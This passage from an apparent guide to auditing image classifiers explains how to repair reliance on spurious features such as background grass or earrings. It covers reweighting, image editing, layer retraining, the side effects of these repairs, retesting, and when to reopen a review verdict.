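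| Drop the label | The label does the harm and the other labels are useful | Google's Cloud Vision stopped returning "man" and "woman" |
| Withdraw the classifier | No repair makes the errors tolerable, or people would object even if there were none | An employer scores applicants' personalities from their faces |

A useful first question is whether a more accurate classifier would satisfy the people who object. It would satisfy customers with facial differences who are rejected by a bank's face check, so the bank should demand better training data and offer another way to log in until the check works for them. Better data won't satisfy job applicants who object to an employer judging their character from a photograph.

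The choice also depends on what each party is able to change. A hospital that bought a finished product usually can't retrain it, but can stop using it on one ward the same day. This kind of restriction also suits an "undecided" verdict, because the hospital can easily lift it later. But it works only if staff follow it, and a doctor in a busy emergency department may run the detector anyway if the software is installed there.

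Dropping a label needs no retraining either, but everyone loses the label, including the people it worked for. If a photo service drops "nurse" because it was applied to female surgeons, nobody can search for nurses any more.

### Reweighting the training images

Suppose that reviewers object to a cow classifier's reliance on grass because a car maker wants to use it to warn drivers. In the 1,000 photographs used earlier to explain phi, grass appears in 75% of the pictures with a cow and 18.75% of those without. Reweighting makes some photographs count more during training and others less, until the two shares are equal. Each group's weight is the number of photographs it would contain if cows and grass were unrelated, divided by the number it does contain:

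weight = (photographs with this label × photographs with this background) / (all photographs × photographs in this group)

For cows on grass, this gives 200 × 300 / (1,000 × 150) = 0.4.

| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 150 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Cow, no grass | 50 | 2.8 | 140 |
| No cow, grass | 150 | 1.6 | 240 |
| No cow, no grass | 650 | about 0.86 | 560 |

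Grass now appears in 30% of the weighted pictures with a cow (60 of 200) and 30% of those without (240 of 800). Phi is zero, because its numerator is 60 × 560 − 140 × 240 = 0. Before the change, half of the pictures with grass contained a cow, compared with 7% of the others. Now both figures are 20%, so grass alone no longer helps to predict the label. The training software applies the weights by multiplying each photograph's contribution to the loss:

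L = −(1/N) · Σ wᵢ · log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Reweighting adds no new information. The 50 photographs of cows without grass count as 140, but they still show the same 50 scenes, and a large network may memorise them. The 200 cow photographs are now equivalent to only about 96 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)² / Σw². If the collection had no photographs of cows without grass, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and the developer would have to find some.

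*Common-Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* reports how well the method works on correlations that Zhang and colleagues found through captions. They calculated the weights from the captions too, so nobody had to label the feature in every image. Worst-group accuracy rose for all twelve pairs they tested, including these six:

| Label and feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average of the groups, before | Average of the groups, after |
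|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, chair | 72.6% | 84.2% | 89.3% | 91.1% |
| Cat, couch | 84.9% | 90.6% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Umbrella, person | 76.1% | 81.4% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Kite, person | 93.7% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Young, glasses | 65.2% | 65.5% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| Receding hairline, grey hair | 18.6% | 33.7% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

For televisions, the worst group was pictures with a chair but no television, and the repair removed over 40% of the errors there. The hairline classifier is still wrong for two thirds of people with dark hair and a receding hairline, which wouldn't be good enough for a clinic like the one on the review sheet. A rival method, BPA, reached 35.1% for this group, but its average fell to 52.1%.

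The calculated weights seem to be about right. For cats and couches, doubling the extra weight on under-represented images gave 90.4% accuracy in the worst group, and halving it gave 88.1%. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training images at random, so the weights may not fully explain these results.

### Adding images that break the pattern

When exceptions to a correlation are scarce, a developer can photograph more of them or edit existing pictures. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the editing. If most of the young people in a collection are women, the software edits one copy of a young woman's photograph to show a young man and another copy to show an old woman. Both copies weaken the link between being young and being female. The original photographs stay in the training set because edited images alone could introduce new biases.

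The software edits the attribute that has the highest mutual information with each label. That statistic can't separate harmful correlations from benign ones, so the software might remove teeth from smiles. A person should therefore approve the list of attributes before any editing begins.

Faulty edits can cancel the benefit of a repair. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks on birds pasted onto land or water scenes, with a watermark that also tended to appear with one label. Swapping the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. When 5% of the edited pictures kept the old label but showed a bird of the wrong class, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%, lower than with no repair.

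Checking a small sample of each kind of edit can prevent this. In a version that repaired both the background and the watermark, all 50 of the bird-swapping edits checked were wrong. Excluding that kind of edit raised worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2%. These edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate parts. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9%, mainly because many edits that passed an automatic check hadn't really changed the background.

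### Retraining or editing part of the network

A developer can save time by retraining only the last layer. On the bird pictures, this raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, nearly as high as retraining the whole network did. That network had already learned from ImageNet what birds look like. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial clues, such as a coloured border. Retraining its last layer gave only 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. Before retraining, this network had learned the clues and almost nothing about the animals, so a new last layer had few useful features to draw on.

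A smaller change can be enough for a single unwanted feature. Many of ImageNet's freight cars have graffiti, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes switching off the internal feature that responds to graffiti. Doing the same for one feature in each of seven classes lowered ordinary accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904 on the test by Neuhaus and colleagues, which uses photographs of a feature without the object.

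Such edits can fail when the network stores a clue in several places, as probably happened with Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma classifier. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that early layers mostly pick up the unwanted feature and later layers mostly lose the wanted one, so no single layer is right for every repair. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), information about a visual cue spreads beyond its original location as the network processes an image, and correcting that location afterwards has little effect.

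Developers who can retrain the whole network may do best by combining methods. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several on chest X-rays, eye scans and handwritten digits. For the X-rays, they split the network's internal numbers into one set for detecting fluid around the lungs and another for the patient's sex, and penalised any dependence between the two:

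total loss = prediction errors + λ · dependence between the sets

Adding this kind of penalty to rebalanced data worked better than rebalancing alone and took about as much computing. The methods helped when the correlation in the training data was strong.

A cruder approach is to penalise large weights and hope the unwanted feature drops out. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, explain how this can backfire. Suppose a real sign of disease and a scanner mark always appear together in the training images. A penalty that favours few non-zero weights will keep only one of them, which may be the scanner mark. A penalty on squared weights shrinks both, so the classifier also relies less on the sign of disease.

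### How removing a feature can do damage

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) proved that removing a feature a classifier shouldn't need can increase its errors, even when the other features determine the answer exactly.

One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. The right answer is y = 2a + 2b + 2c, and the unwanted feature is s = a + 2b − 2c. The model has seen only one training example, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many combinations of weights fit this example, and training tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squares:

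- Without s, the model learns 2a. The sum of squares is 4.
- With s, it learns a + s. The sum of squares is 2.

Substituting the definition of s turns the second model into 2a + 2b − 2c. It now makes a guess about b and c, which never varied in training. The guess is right for b and wrong for c:

| New example | Right answer | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
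| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If the two rows represented two groups of patients, removing s would harm the first group and help the second, and nobody could have predicted from the training data which group it would harm.

Khani and Liang found a similar split in photographs. They trained small networks to detect lipstick in CelebA faces, with and without an extra input for whether the person wore earrings.

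| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the earring input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

A developer who reported only worst-group accuracy would announce a gain of 26 percentage points without disclosing that the software now makes over three times as many mistakes about people who wear both. The networks were trained on just 1,000 labelled photographs, and the earrings were still visible in their input, so making a large network ignore earrings altogether could have quite a different effect.

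A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three causes of lost accuracy, which need different remedies. The remaining evidence may be poor, as in a blurred photograph, in which case sharper images would help. The removal may have damaged useful evidence, as when hiding an athlete's gender also hides the weights the athlete is lifting, and then the developer needs a more precise edit. Or the training data may vary too little, as in the example with a, b and c.

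To address the lack of varied data, Khani and Liang used the original network to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new network on them without the earring input. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy for people who wore only earrings kept nearly all of its gain, at 58.7%.

Balanced data don't guarantee that a model ignores a feature. In another of their examples, the training data consist of two cases with different labels, and both have the unwanted feature. The feature therefore contains no information about the label, but the model still gives it a weight of 1/3. After reweighting, the developer still has to change the feature in some test images and see whether the model's answers change.

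These risks are a good reason to leave benign correlations alone. For example, Alavi found that repairs on the cat and dog pictures lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups where it should not have changed, according to the theory. The clues had been helping the network label animals it couldn't recognise. But none of these experiments began with a correlation that reviewers had called benign, so we don't know how much accuracy a smile detector would lose by ignoring teeth.

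### When one repair exposes another shortcut

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) compares repairing shortcuts to the fairground game because fixing one can make another appear. It reports that even methods designed to combat shortcuts perform poorly when an image contains several.

One cause is that the model relies more on the remaining features. In an example by Khani and Liang, a model gives two unwanted features a weight of 2/3 each, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. On the CelebA faces, they compared networks given both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with networks given only earrings. Without hair colour, accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

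Alavi describes a second cause, which doesn't require any increase in reliance. Suppose a bird's appearance adds 3 points towards the right answer, the background adds or subtracts 4, and a watermark adds or subtracts 2. The network is right if the total is positive.

| Picture | Before the repair | After removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark misleads | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
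| Both mislead | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The repair corrects the second picture. It also leaves the first with a much smaller margin, because the background no longer makes up for the watermark. If the bird is partly hidden and contributes only 1 point, the network now gets the first picture wrong. The measured accuracies followed this pattern:

| Repair | Group in which only the other feature misleads | Worst group |
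|---|---|---|
| Background | 97.3% → 93.5% | 66.5% → 93.4% |
| Watermark | 91.9% → 86.2% | 66.5% → 85.8% |

Repairing both features raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%, so a developer who finds a second shortcut has good reason to repair it too. The losses from a partial repair can be much larger when many clues remain. In cat and dog pictures with eight artificial clues, repairing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four pointed to the wrong animal.

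Alavi recommends reporting the accuracy of every group. That is sensible for two or three features, but ten yes-or-no features produce over a thousand groups, most of them nearly empty. After a repair, a developer can at least test each of the other suspected correlations separately.

### Testing the repaired classifier

A repair can look complete because the test images don't reveal what is still wrong. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a skin-lesion classifier trained on pictures in which harmless lesions often appeared beside a colourful patch. The researchers trained it not to use the patch as evidence for "benign", and it then did well on pictures without patches. But it still used the patch as evidence against "malignant", which has much the same effect when there are only two answers. A picture of a melanoma beside a patch could reveal this. The researchers then discouraged the classifier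 from using the patch either way.

The developer should therefore repeat the test that led to the verdict, using new photographs in which the feature points to the wrong answer. Retraining several times with different random seeds also helps, because D'Amour and colleagues found that results can vary with the seed. The organisation that uses the classifier should write down what counts as success before it sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept a rise from 18.6% to 33.7% because the figure nearly doubled.

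### What to record and when to reopen a verdict

The review sheet already holds the task, the evidence, the verdict and the dissent. After a repair, it needs a few more entries:

- the exact version of the model, its training data and any probability cut-off
- the remedy, and why the organisation rejected the others
- the accuracy of each tested group before and after
- the name of the person who decided, and the date of the next review

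A verdict applies to a stated use, so it can become outdated even if nobody touches the network. For the hair-loss clinic on the example sheet, these events should reopen it:

| Event | Example | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New users | The clinic starts advertising to women, who appear in only nine photographs of its worst group | Collect more photographs and measure accuracy for women |
| New data | Visitors send selfies from a phone that brightens dark hair | Repeat the test of reliance on pictures from that phone |
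| New model version | The developer retrains the network on more faces | Repeat all the tests, including those for correlations that seemed harmless |
| Changed law | A legislature bans part of the service or allows new kinds of testing | Check whether the use is still legal and whether a missing test is now possible |
| A complaint | A visitor with dark hair says the website gave false reassurance | Test similar photographs and answer the visitor in writing |

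A change in the law can be a reason to revisit a verdict even if no measurement has changed. For example, a hospital that recorded "undecided" because it couldn't compare error rates by race should reopen the case now that the Digital Omnibus may allow the comparison.

One complaint is enough reason to run a test, but not to change the verdict, since the person may be right that there was harm but wrong about what caused it. If the test finds nothing, the clinic should keep the complaint on file, because three similar ones from people with the same hair colour would be harder to dismiss.

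Many errors never lead to a complaint. A visitor whom the website wrongly reassures has no reason to write to the clinic and may find out only years later. The clinic therefore also needs to repeat the tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year. Between reviews, it can track the share of visitors with dark hair, which doesn't require knowing whose hairline is really receding. If that share rises, a larger proportion of visitors belongs to the group for which the classifier does worst.
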